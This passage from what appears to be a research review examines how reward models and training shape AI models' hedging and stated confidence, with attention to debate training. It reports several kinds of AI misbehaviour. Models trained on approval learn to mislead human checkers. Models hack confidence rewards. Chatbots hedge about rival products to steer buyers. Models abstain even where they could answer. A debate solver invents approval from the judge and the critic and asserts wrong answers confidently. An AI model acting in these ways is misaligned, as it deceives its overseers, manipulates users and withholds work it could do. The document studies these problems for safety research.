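P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia game with Marvin, also scored the game's opening phrases with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with boosters 0.82 and statements with hedges −1.86. By the formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements gives a predicted chance of more than 99% that a person will prefer the plain one. For a plain statement against a boosted one, the predicted chance is about 96%.

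The annotators' preferences were much milder than the reward model's. In four datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train the model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Annotators didn't favor boosters either, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. The reward model seems to have turned this slight dislike of hedges into a heavy penalty.

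Annotators may have been rejecting mistakes rather than hedges. If writers hedge more when they are wrong, hedged texts contain more mistakes, and an annotator who cared only about accuracy would reject them more often. Hedges are far easier to detect than mistakes, so a reward model could then learn to penalize hedges partly because writers had used them honestly.

Numerical confidence ratings have a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of good and bad responses and added a line giving the writer's confidence from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same response differed only in this number, the scorers consistently rated the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 above the one with 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad. When the bad response had a high number and the good one a low number, the scorers rated the bad response higher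 much more often than before.

The bias found in these 2024 experiments was still there in 2026. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one from OpenAssistant and several near the top of a public leaderboard. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a good scorer should rank plain right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers.

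None of the five did this reliably. On average, they picked the right answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer contained the hedge. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that led the leaderboard, the drop was 27.1 points. On school mathematics problems, it chose a hedged right answer over a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong and identical apart from the hedge, it chose the hedged one 0.7% of the time.

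The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty, at 9.4 points, but only because it did no better than chance on these questions even without hedges. The only clear case of a scorer favoring hedges on wrong answers was a reward model by the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on a dataset of questions with plausible wrong answers.

On JudgeBiasBench, changes in assertiveness reversed only 6.3% of the same Skywork model's correct verdicts. The difference is probably due to length, because Fein and colleagues tested single sentences in which the hedge was about half of the text, while JudgeBiasBench used full responses that differed in many other ways. A hedge in a long debate speech probably lowers a score less than the short-answer tests suggest.

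Even so, a small penalty can matter in training, because the algorithm often compares responses by the same model to the same prompt, and these tend to be similar. If two speeches make nearly the same case, a slight but consistent penalty for "I'm not sure" may determine which one the algorithm reinforces.

The penalty turned out to be fairly easy to remove from the reward models. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, did the same for plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction *p* of length 1. For each new activation *h*, they then subtracted the part lying along that direction:

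h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The average penalty fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The corrected reward models usually preferred plain wording on questions they could answer and hedged wording on questions they got wrong. Their preference for hedges therefore came to depend on whether they could answer the question, which may differ from whether the speaker could.

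Fein and colleagues did not train a language model against a corrected scorer, so the effect on a model's wording is uncertain. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure to another. For instance, models tend to write longer answers when unsure, because they qualify and elaborate, so a length penalty meant to stop padding could also discourage hedging.

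### What the scores do to a model's wording

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the language model's answers. If hedged answers get lower scores, the language model should learn to hedge less. Early comparisons of models before and after RLHF fit this prediction.

Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. One had only learned to predict text, another had also learned to imitate examples written by people, and the third had gone through RLHF. The first two used more hedges than boosters, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of RLHF, because the GPT-3 models may have differed in other ways and the Llama 2 chat models had gone through two kinds of extra training.

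Leng and colleagues made a tighter comparison, between versions of the same models from just before and just after preference training. They asked each model multiple-choice questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions gave a range of ratings, while the later ones gave mostly high ones. The researchers also trained two models and found that standard RLHF generally raised accuracy but made stated confidence a worse guide to it.

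Zhou and colleagues tested nine chat models in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained a hedge, a booster or anything in between. When the researchers asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty, boosters appeared in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A model doesn't need boosters such as "undoubtedly" to sound sure, since people in the Marvin game relied on plain statements almost as often as on boosted ones. The OpenAssistant reward model scored plain statements highest, which may explain why trained models state most things flatly and seldom use boosters.

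Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing in ways that have little to do with hedges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. They used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments on this task and one that imitated the preferences of people who had compared chatbots on a public website. They also trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because most people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

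The researchers then gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. People approved more of the model's outputs after its training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be right.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong human verdicts before training | Wrong human verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
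| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The effect was strongest on wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. People also became more confident in these mistaken judgments. Their comments suggest that the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and make consistent arguments for false claims.

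Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary training can teach a model to win approval for wrong answers, without any instruction to deceive. They did not count hedges, so their study can't show that confident wording fooled anyone. The model also had no opponent, and a second debater could have pointed out the invented evidence.

The models in these comparisons date from 2020 to 2024, and training methods have changed since. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 finding by Yoon and colleagues that models trained to reason at length express uncertainty as they backtrack and consider alternatives. Models without this training rarely do. But these expressions appear while the model works towards an answer, so a debate judge who sees only the finished speech would miss them.

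### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Models can learn to leave out their doubts even from a scorer that has no opinion about wording. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point to the way most tests score answers, with one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model thinks its best guess has a probability *p* of being right, then

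expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 8 right and scores 68. The second model ranks higher despite giving 32 false answers, so a developer who trains for a high score will end up with a model that guesses.

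Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The changing answers revealed the model's uncertainty, but a reader who saw only one would have had no sign of it. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

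Most well-known tests follow this scheme. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. It names one partial exception, WildBench, which scores conversations out of 10. But WildBench's scoring guide still suggests a lower mark for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with small factual errors.

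The same arithmetic applies when right-or-wrong grading is itself the training reward, as it often is for mathematics and code. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes subtracting points for wrong answers, and notes that with a penalty of zero this becomes the usual reward, under which a model should always answer.

This argument is about declining to answer, and it applies less directly to hedging. A grader that checks only the date gives full marks to "I think it was in March 1987" if the date is right. Training with such a grader doesn't reward the model for dropping the hedge or for hedging where it is likely to be wrong. A model grader with the bias that EMBER measured does penalize the hedge. Grading on correctness alone can therefore explain why models guess, but fully explaining why their guesses sound sure probably also requires graders that score unhedged answers higher.

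### What a hedge from a current model is worth

If training gives models little reason to hedge in the right places, their hedges should be a poor guide to their mistakes. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* on five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions but never asked the models how sure they were. Each question had a complete version and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

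The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. Only 2.1% contained emphatic wording such as "definitely", and the rest were mostly plain statements. The share without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Hedges did appear more often on wrong answers (24.7%) than on right ones (11.1%). As a result, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. That is a real difference, but most errors came without any warning. For a signal that is either present or absent, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates:

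0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 ≈ 0.57.

Sadi and colleagues used a three-level wording scale and got 0.56. If every unhedged answer counts as boosted, Yule's Y is about 0.24, compared with 0.59 for the debater in the earlier example.

When questions were missing details, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they had to guess what the question referred to, and their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

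An unprompted hedge is therefore weak evidence that a claim is wrong. Suppose a debater's claims are wrong 10% of the time and it hedges at the same rates as these models. A hedged claim would then be wrong about 20% of the time and an unhedged one about 9%. The judge would have some reason to check the hedged claim first, but rejecting it would usually be a mistake. The lack of a hedge should barely reassure the judge, because it lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 9%.

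The acceptance formula from the puzzle experiment gives a similar result. The hedging rates here are 24.7% for wrong claims and 11.1% for right ones. If a judge accepts hedged claims 40 percentage points less often than unhedged ones, hedging widens the gap in acceptance between right and wrong claims by 0.40 × (0.247 − 0.111), or about 5 points. The judge would accept about 10 points fewer wrong claims, but also about 4 points fewer right ones.

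Some features of the study may have made the models look worse than they are. The instructions were to answer "accurately and concisely", which discourages qualifications, and the models that could reason at length used their lowest reasoning setting. The raters also grouped "likely" with plain statements. They agreed only moderately when they first rated the wording, so they reread the definitions and rated it again. The study also left out the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose hedges may be better placed.

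Part of the difficulty is turning probabilities into words, even when a model has the probabilities. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026) showed nine models, including GPT-5.4, the output of an imaginary forecasting system. They asked each model to pick one phrase for how likely an event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the forecast was. The models usually picked the same phrases when they saw the same numbers again, but they did not reliably pick stronger phrases for higher numbers, especially when describing certainty.

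Giving the models the exact summary figures, so they had nothing to calculate, did not fix this. The test used someone else's forecasts, and a model might describe its own doubts better or worse. But if the same weakness applies to its own doubts, a debater with a good internal estimate of its chances of being wrong could still describe them in words that mislead the judge.

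## What models learn when training rewards stated uncertainty

Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to say how sure it is, and many reward models give hedged answers lower scores. Developers can change this by making the reward depend on the model's stated confidence. What the model then learns depends mostly on what the reward compares that confidence with.

### Scoring a stated probability

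A proper scoring rule is a rule for scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, from 1950. It takes the stated probability *q* and the outcome *a*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and squares the difference:

loss = (q − a)².

A speaker who says "90%" loses 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the speaker is right with probability *p*, the expected loss is

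p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Once the speaker has settled on an answer, its stated confidence cannot change *p*(1 − *p*). The other term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the speaker minimizes its expected loss by reporting its true chance of being right. A speaker who is right 90% of the time has an expected loss of 0.09 if it reports 0.9, and 0.18 if it understates its confidence as 0.6.

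Some sensible-looking rules reward overstated confidence. If the loss were the absolute difference between *q* and *a* instead of its square, the same speaker would expect to lose 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, or 0.9 − 0.8*q*. This is smallest at *q* = 1, so the speaker would minimize its expected loss by claiming to be certain.

The Brier score also penalizes a speaker who is calibrated but states the same confidence for every answer. Suppose half of a speaker's answers are 90% likely to be right and the other half 50%. Saying "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the average loss is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for saying "90%" for the first half and "50%" for the second. The score therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration, but computing it requires knowing whether each answer was right.

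### Training against an answer key

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about a question, answer it and then state its confidence as a number. The reward adds a point for a right answer to the Brier score:

reward = a − (q − a)².

If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

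Adding a scoring rule to a correctness reward can also lead a model to give answers it knows are wrong. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, and it has no lower limit. If a model's best guess is 50% likely to be right, an honest report gets an expected 0.5 + ln(0.5), or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets exactly 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly whenever its best guess is less than about 65% likely to be right. With the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer also gets 0, but an honest report gets an expected p², where p is the probability that the best guess is right, so the model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose.

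Damani and colleagues tried rewards that were open to this kind of exploitation but did not show a concrete case of it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports confidence reward hacking on practical datasets when a model learns correctness and calibration together. A rule that is proper for scoring confidence reports may be unsafe when the model also chooses the answer it reports confidence in.

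The main experiment with the Brier reward used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares the results with those of the original model and of a copy rewarded only for correctness. Calibration error here means the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

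| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions like those in training** | | | |
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other datasets, averaged** | | | |
| Original model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

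The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, as they would be for a model that always claimed to be certain. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

Discrimination improved less. On the familiar questions, the Brier-trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, which still leaves many confident mistakes. The probabilities that the right-or-wrong model assigned to the words of its answers did slightly better, at 0.72, so they already contained useful information about its mistakes that was missing from its written output. On the other datasets, the Brier-trained model's stated confidence did better, at 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the answer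 probabilities.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but removes the incentive to answer wrongly. The model, Llama 3 8B, first answers a trivia question. That answer then stays fixed while training adjusts only the confidence the model gives it, from 0 to 10. A small cap prevents an infinite loss when the model gives a wrong answer full confidence. The method needs questions with reference answers, but not labels for how confident the model should be.

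Before training, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report substantially better calibration after training, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. They also tested a method that needs no training, which samples several answers to each question and measures how well they agree. Its calibration error was 0.11 and its AUROC 0.82, which shows how much information about a model's uncertainty can be missing from its stated confidence. Two methods by Leng and colleagues for correcting reward models that favor high confidence ratings left the calibration error at 0.33 and 0.36.

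A debate judge mostly reads words, not ratings from 0 to 10. An older method trains on a listener's reaction to the words. In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), one model answered trivia questions while another played a listener who decided whether to accept each answer. Training favored right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. This widened the gap in expressed confidence between right and wrong answers, and the models declined to answer more often. They also gave far more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

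The listener in this game is in much the same position as a debate judge, but the answer key determines which of the listener's decisions count as successes. Without the key, training could reward only the listener's acceptance of an answer. That reward might teach a model to get wrong answers accepted, since models trained on human approval became better at this in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

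### Matching hedges to the model's own doubt

An answer key shows how often a model is right, which may differ from how unsure it is, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. To study the model's uncertainty, researchers compare its wording with how consistently it answers.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a measure for this. They sample 20 more answers to a question and take the share that do not contradict the original answer as the model's confidence in it. A judge model then estimates how likely a reader would think the answer is, going by its wording. For a response with one claim,

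faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|,

where decisiveness is that estimate. If 12 of the 20 samples agree with an answer, confidence is 0.6. Stating the answer flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, gives a faithfulness of 0.6, and wording that suggests a 65% chance gives 0.95. The researchers average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain then gets about 0.5, as does one that hedges at random.

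The models in that study, from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt because they didn't hedge at all. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things. Most other scores stayed below 0.6. The models hedged some answers they would have repeated if asked again, and didn't hedge others they would have contradicted.

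Results for later models are mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) converted hedged sentences into confidence scores and tested how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. On short factual questions, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, counting refusals as zero confidence. The same instruction raised GPT-5's AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53. Evidently, some models can express their uncertainty usefully but don't unless asked.

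A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way, so that its "perhaps" means what most people mean by "probably". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge. They checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge elsewhere.

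The prediction was off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A judge who had learned what a debater means by "likely" in medicine could therefore be misled by the same word in a debate about history.

The hedges also had similar meanings. Within a dataset, the average confidence behind each of a model's hedges typically varied by less than 30% of the overall average, although the model's confidence in individual answers ranged from almost none to complete. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a stable order, partly because the ranking included plain statements as an option. When Liu and Cohan left plain statements out, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, whether a claim has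 a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has.

Training can considerably improve how well a model's hedges match its own uncertainty, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues describe Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often each answer conflicted with the others. Another model then rewrote the answers with matching hedges, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 and "very likely" for one between 0.80 and 0.90. They trained the original model to imitate the rewritten answers. This process uses no reward, so the model has no score to exploit.

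The three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on Yona and colleagues' measure before training and 0.71 to 0.79 after it. Asking the original models to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. The largest model improved about as much on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

Faithful answers can still be strange. On the hard test questions, one tuned model described about 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". For example, it might name a film's director and add that it is almost impossible that he directed it. This wording reflects how rarely the model would repeat the name. The method also does nothing about errors that the model would repeat every time. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model can be confidently wrong and mislead people.

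Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithful hedging is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. They define metacognition as awareness of one's own uncertainty and the ability to act on it. In the studies they review, the AUROC of models' confidence on factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. A model that hedges can give those answers and mark them as doubtful.

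They also warn that a model may learn to sound uncertain without its wording reflecting its internal uncertainty. For example, it could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. Fixed training examples make this more likely, because a hedge that matched the model's uncertainty when the researchers wrote it becomes false once the model learns the fact. That would be a particular problem for a debater, because its abilities keep changing during training.

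### When a reward teaches a model to stop answering

Declining to answer is an extreme form of hedging, and researchers have rewarded it directly. A common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes the version with λ = 1 because its threshold stays at 50% however hard the questions are. It proposes basing the reward for abstaining on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed. The reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

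In theory, the basic scheme encourages honesty, since a model with accurate estimates of its chances of being correct does best by abstaining below the threshold and answering above it. In practice, models learn this behavior imperfectly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems with different penalties. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where it should have abstained. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it abstained on 11% of the problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. It therefore abstained more often on the harder problems, as intended, but still attempted most of them.

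At four times the critical penalty, the model abstained even on problems that it always solved. Answering those problems was the better choice, because answering beat abstaining whenever the chance of being correct was above 90%. But the model's overall accuracy when it answered had reached only 77% to 80%, so answering was worse than abstaining on average. The model seems to have learned partly from that average and not only from its chances on each problem.

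*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) traces a similar collapse to failure on hard questions, which taught a model to avoid easy ones too. The researchers trained Qwen models on a mixture of easier and harder trivia questions, with a penalty for errors. Within ten training steps, the models had largely stopped attempting questions they could still answer well when forced to. When the researchers repeated the training of the smaller model without the reward signal from the harder questions, its typical probability of attempting an answer stayed at 100% in all three runs.

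An alternative reward scored the model's reports for accuracy and calibration together, without making abstaining a separate action. Under this reward, the models answered more questions as their accuracy and calibration improved. The larger model also recovered from the collapse late in training, though this result comes from a single run.

These models were small and the action was a single phrase, "I don't know", but hedging could spread in the same way abstention did. A phrase such as "I may be wrong" fits almost any claim, so rewarding a model for using it on doubtful claims could lead the model to use it also on claims it has every reason to state without hedging.

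### Penalizing hedges by counting them

Developers sometimes worry about the opposite, that a model will hedge to avoid being marked wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses this problem while training a model to write long image descriptions. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each description with a reference description, checks every difference against the image and lists the errors. A description that calls a coat "red or brown" is harder to fault than one that calls it red, so vague wording could raise the score without improving the description.

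The judge's instructions therefore treat a hedge as an error if the image clearly shows the answer. On top of this, a program counts hedging phrases and reduces the reward *R* when there are too many:

R × exp(−c × max(0, n − n_free)).

Here *n* is the number of hedging phrases, including words like "possibly" and "seems", approximations like "roughly", and alternatives like "red or brown". The free quota n_free is one phrase per 90 words, rounded down, and *c* is 0.1. A 270-word description can contain three hedges without a penalty. If it contains eight, it exceeds the quota by five, and the reward falls to about 61% of its original value.

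*ClaimDiff-RL* does measure the penalty's effect on hedging. The model trained with the penalty used 0.89 hedging phrases per 100 words, and the one trained without it used 1.75. The number of false details per description hardly changed (1.52 with the penalty and 1.60 without). The paper does not report how often the model hedged before this training, so the comparison shows that the penalty suppresses hedging but not that the reward had taught the model to hedge.

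The same experiments give clearer evidence of learned evasion, but the model evaded by saying less, which was an easy way to avoid mistakes. In two comparison runs, the judge gave each description a single score from 0 to 10, with instructions to penalize strategic hedging and not to reward length. The model's descriptions became much shorter, with fewer false details and more missing facts. In the run without a reference description, its score for counting objects on a separate test fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

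The word count treats a justified doubt about a blurred sign the same as an evasive one about a coat in plain view, and the paper acknowledges that a model could learn to hedge with phrases the program doesn't recognize. The judge's own rule is better targeted, but it works because the judge can look at the image. A debate judge often has no such way to check whether a doubt is justified.

Like the penalty, a bonus for hedging would not be a proper scoring rule, because it would depend on how many hedges a model uses and not on whether the hedged claims are true.

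### Hedging someone else's claims

A count of hedges also doesn't show whose claims the speaker is casting doubt on. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog. Some used a search page and others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and, in three of the groups, told the chatbots to persuade people to choose those books.

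The chatbots praised the sponsored books and described the others with caveats, warnings and lukewarm wording. In the basic persuasion group, this "active hedging" was 55 percentage points more common for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbots were hedging to steer the choice toward those books, not because the others were worse.

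The researchers told the models to promote particular books, and no training reward taught them one-sided hedging. The experiments show that current models can use this tactic to persuade, but not that they would discover it during debate training.

In the basic persuasion group, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. Of the eleven tactics the researchers tracked, active hedging was the strongest predictor of success, ahead of flat descriptions of the other books and appeals to the customer's tastes. This link may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their tactics as each conversation developed. Some customers may have invited more caveats and also been easier to persuade.

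Only 22.3% of people in the basic persuasion group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide their intent, the hedging gap narrowed to 38 points and 14.6% of people reported bias. In that condition, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book.

In a debate, the equivalent tactic would be to raise doubts about the opponent's evidence while stating one's own case without hedging. A judge who rewards cautious language might mistake this for humility. But the opponent could challenge the doubts, while nobody in the bookshop defended the unsponsored books.

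## What debate training has taught debaters about sounding sure

In debate training, the reward is the judge's verdict, so debaters end up with whatever wording wins, and researchers have to read the transcripts to find out what that is. By contrast, developers who score stated confidence against an answer key, or penalize hedging words, choose the direction in which a model's wording will change. Only a few teams have trained debaters on verdicts, and they mainly wanted to know whether the judge or the debaters became more accurate. Their transcripts still contain useful evidence about tone and about whether a trained debater will admit that its opponent is right.

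Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear success with debate training. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model read a short story and argued over a question about it, one for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on people's verdicts, saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

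Debaters who are assigned a side have little room to be candid. One defending the wrong answer loses if it concedes, and its wording doesn't show which answer it would have chosen itself. In one debate between two copies of the fully trained model about why a family is travelling, one copy writes that the reason is "explicitly stated" as missionary work, and the other that it is "explicitly stated" as financial gain. Neither quotes a passage that states a reason for the trip. This is a single transcript, and the model first learned to debate by imitating people and GPT-4, so the phrase may not come from training on verdicts.

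### A solver with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave their debaters more freedom. Their solver chooses its own answer to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic can confirm the answer as well as attack it. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge. The researchers told the judge to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the solver's final answer is right. The debaters reason in private before they write the text that the judge sees. The researchers had the correct answers but, in debate training, used them only to measure progress.

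For comparison, they trained a solver on the judge's verdicts with no critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because the judge was accepting wrong answers more and more often. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and the solver kept its peak accuracy. They trained a third solver directly on the correct answers, and its accuracy shows roughly how much improvement was possible.

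| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate recovered (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63), or about 45%, of the gap between the first and third solvers, a gain of only two percentage points in accuracy. Avoiding the later decline probably matters more, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

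The solver without a critic adopted an authoritative tone and also began writing approving comments in the voices of the judge and the absent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

One of its wrong solutions shows how these habits combined. The problem asks in how many orders a secretary might type the letters that remain after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 is already done. The solver assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at any point during the typing, or the secretary could have finished it before lunch. After reaching 128, the solver invents a critic who finds no flaws and a judge who approves, then adds, "Confident. I'm right. Easy derivation. 128 is correct," and the real judge accepts the answer.

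It is hard to say how much the confident wording contributed, because it appeared together with the invented approval and the mathematical shortcuts. The judge's written evaluations also became more superficial during training, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic present, the solver's solutions late in training did not show the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic therefore seems to have reduced the solver's bluster, but the critic's own bluster increased.

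### Why the critic stopped conceding

The critic's standard prompt calls it an "Honest Broker" and tells it to confirm a solution if it finds no material flaw. Early in training it often conceded. By late training it rarely did, and it behaved the same way when a different prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solver. With both prompts, it learned to look for real gaps in the solution and, if it found none, to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex.

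The reward explains this well. The critic receives the share of the judge's eight votes that go against the solver. It gets nothing if it confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to the solver, but 0.125 if it raises a quibble that sways one vote. Kenton and colleagues report that quibbles occasionally earned such partial rewards but rarely won a majority. Objecting earns more reward than conceding whenever it attracts more votes on average, whether or not the critic has found anything wrong.

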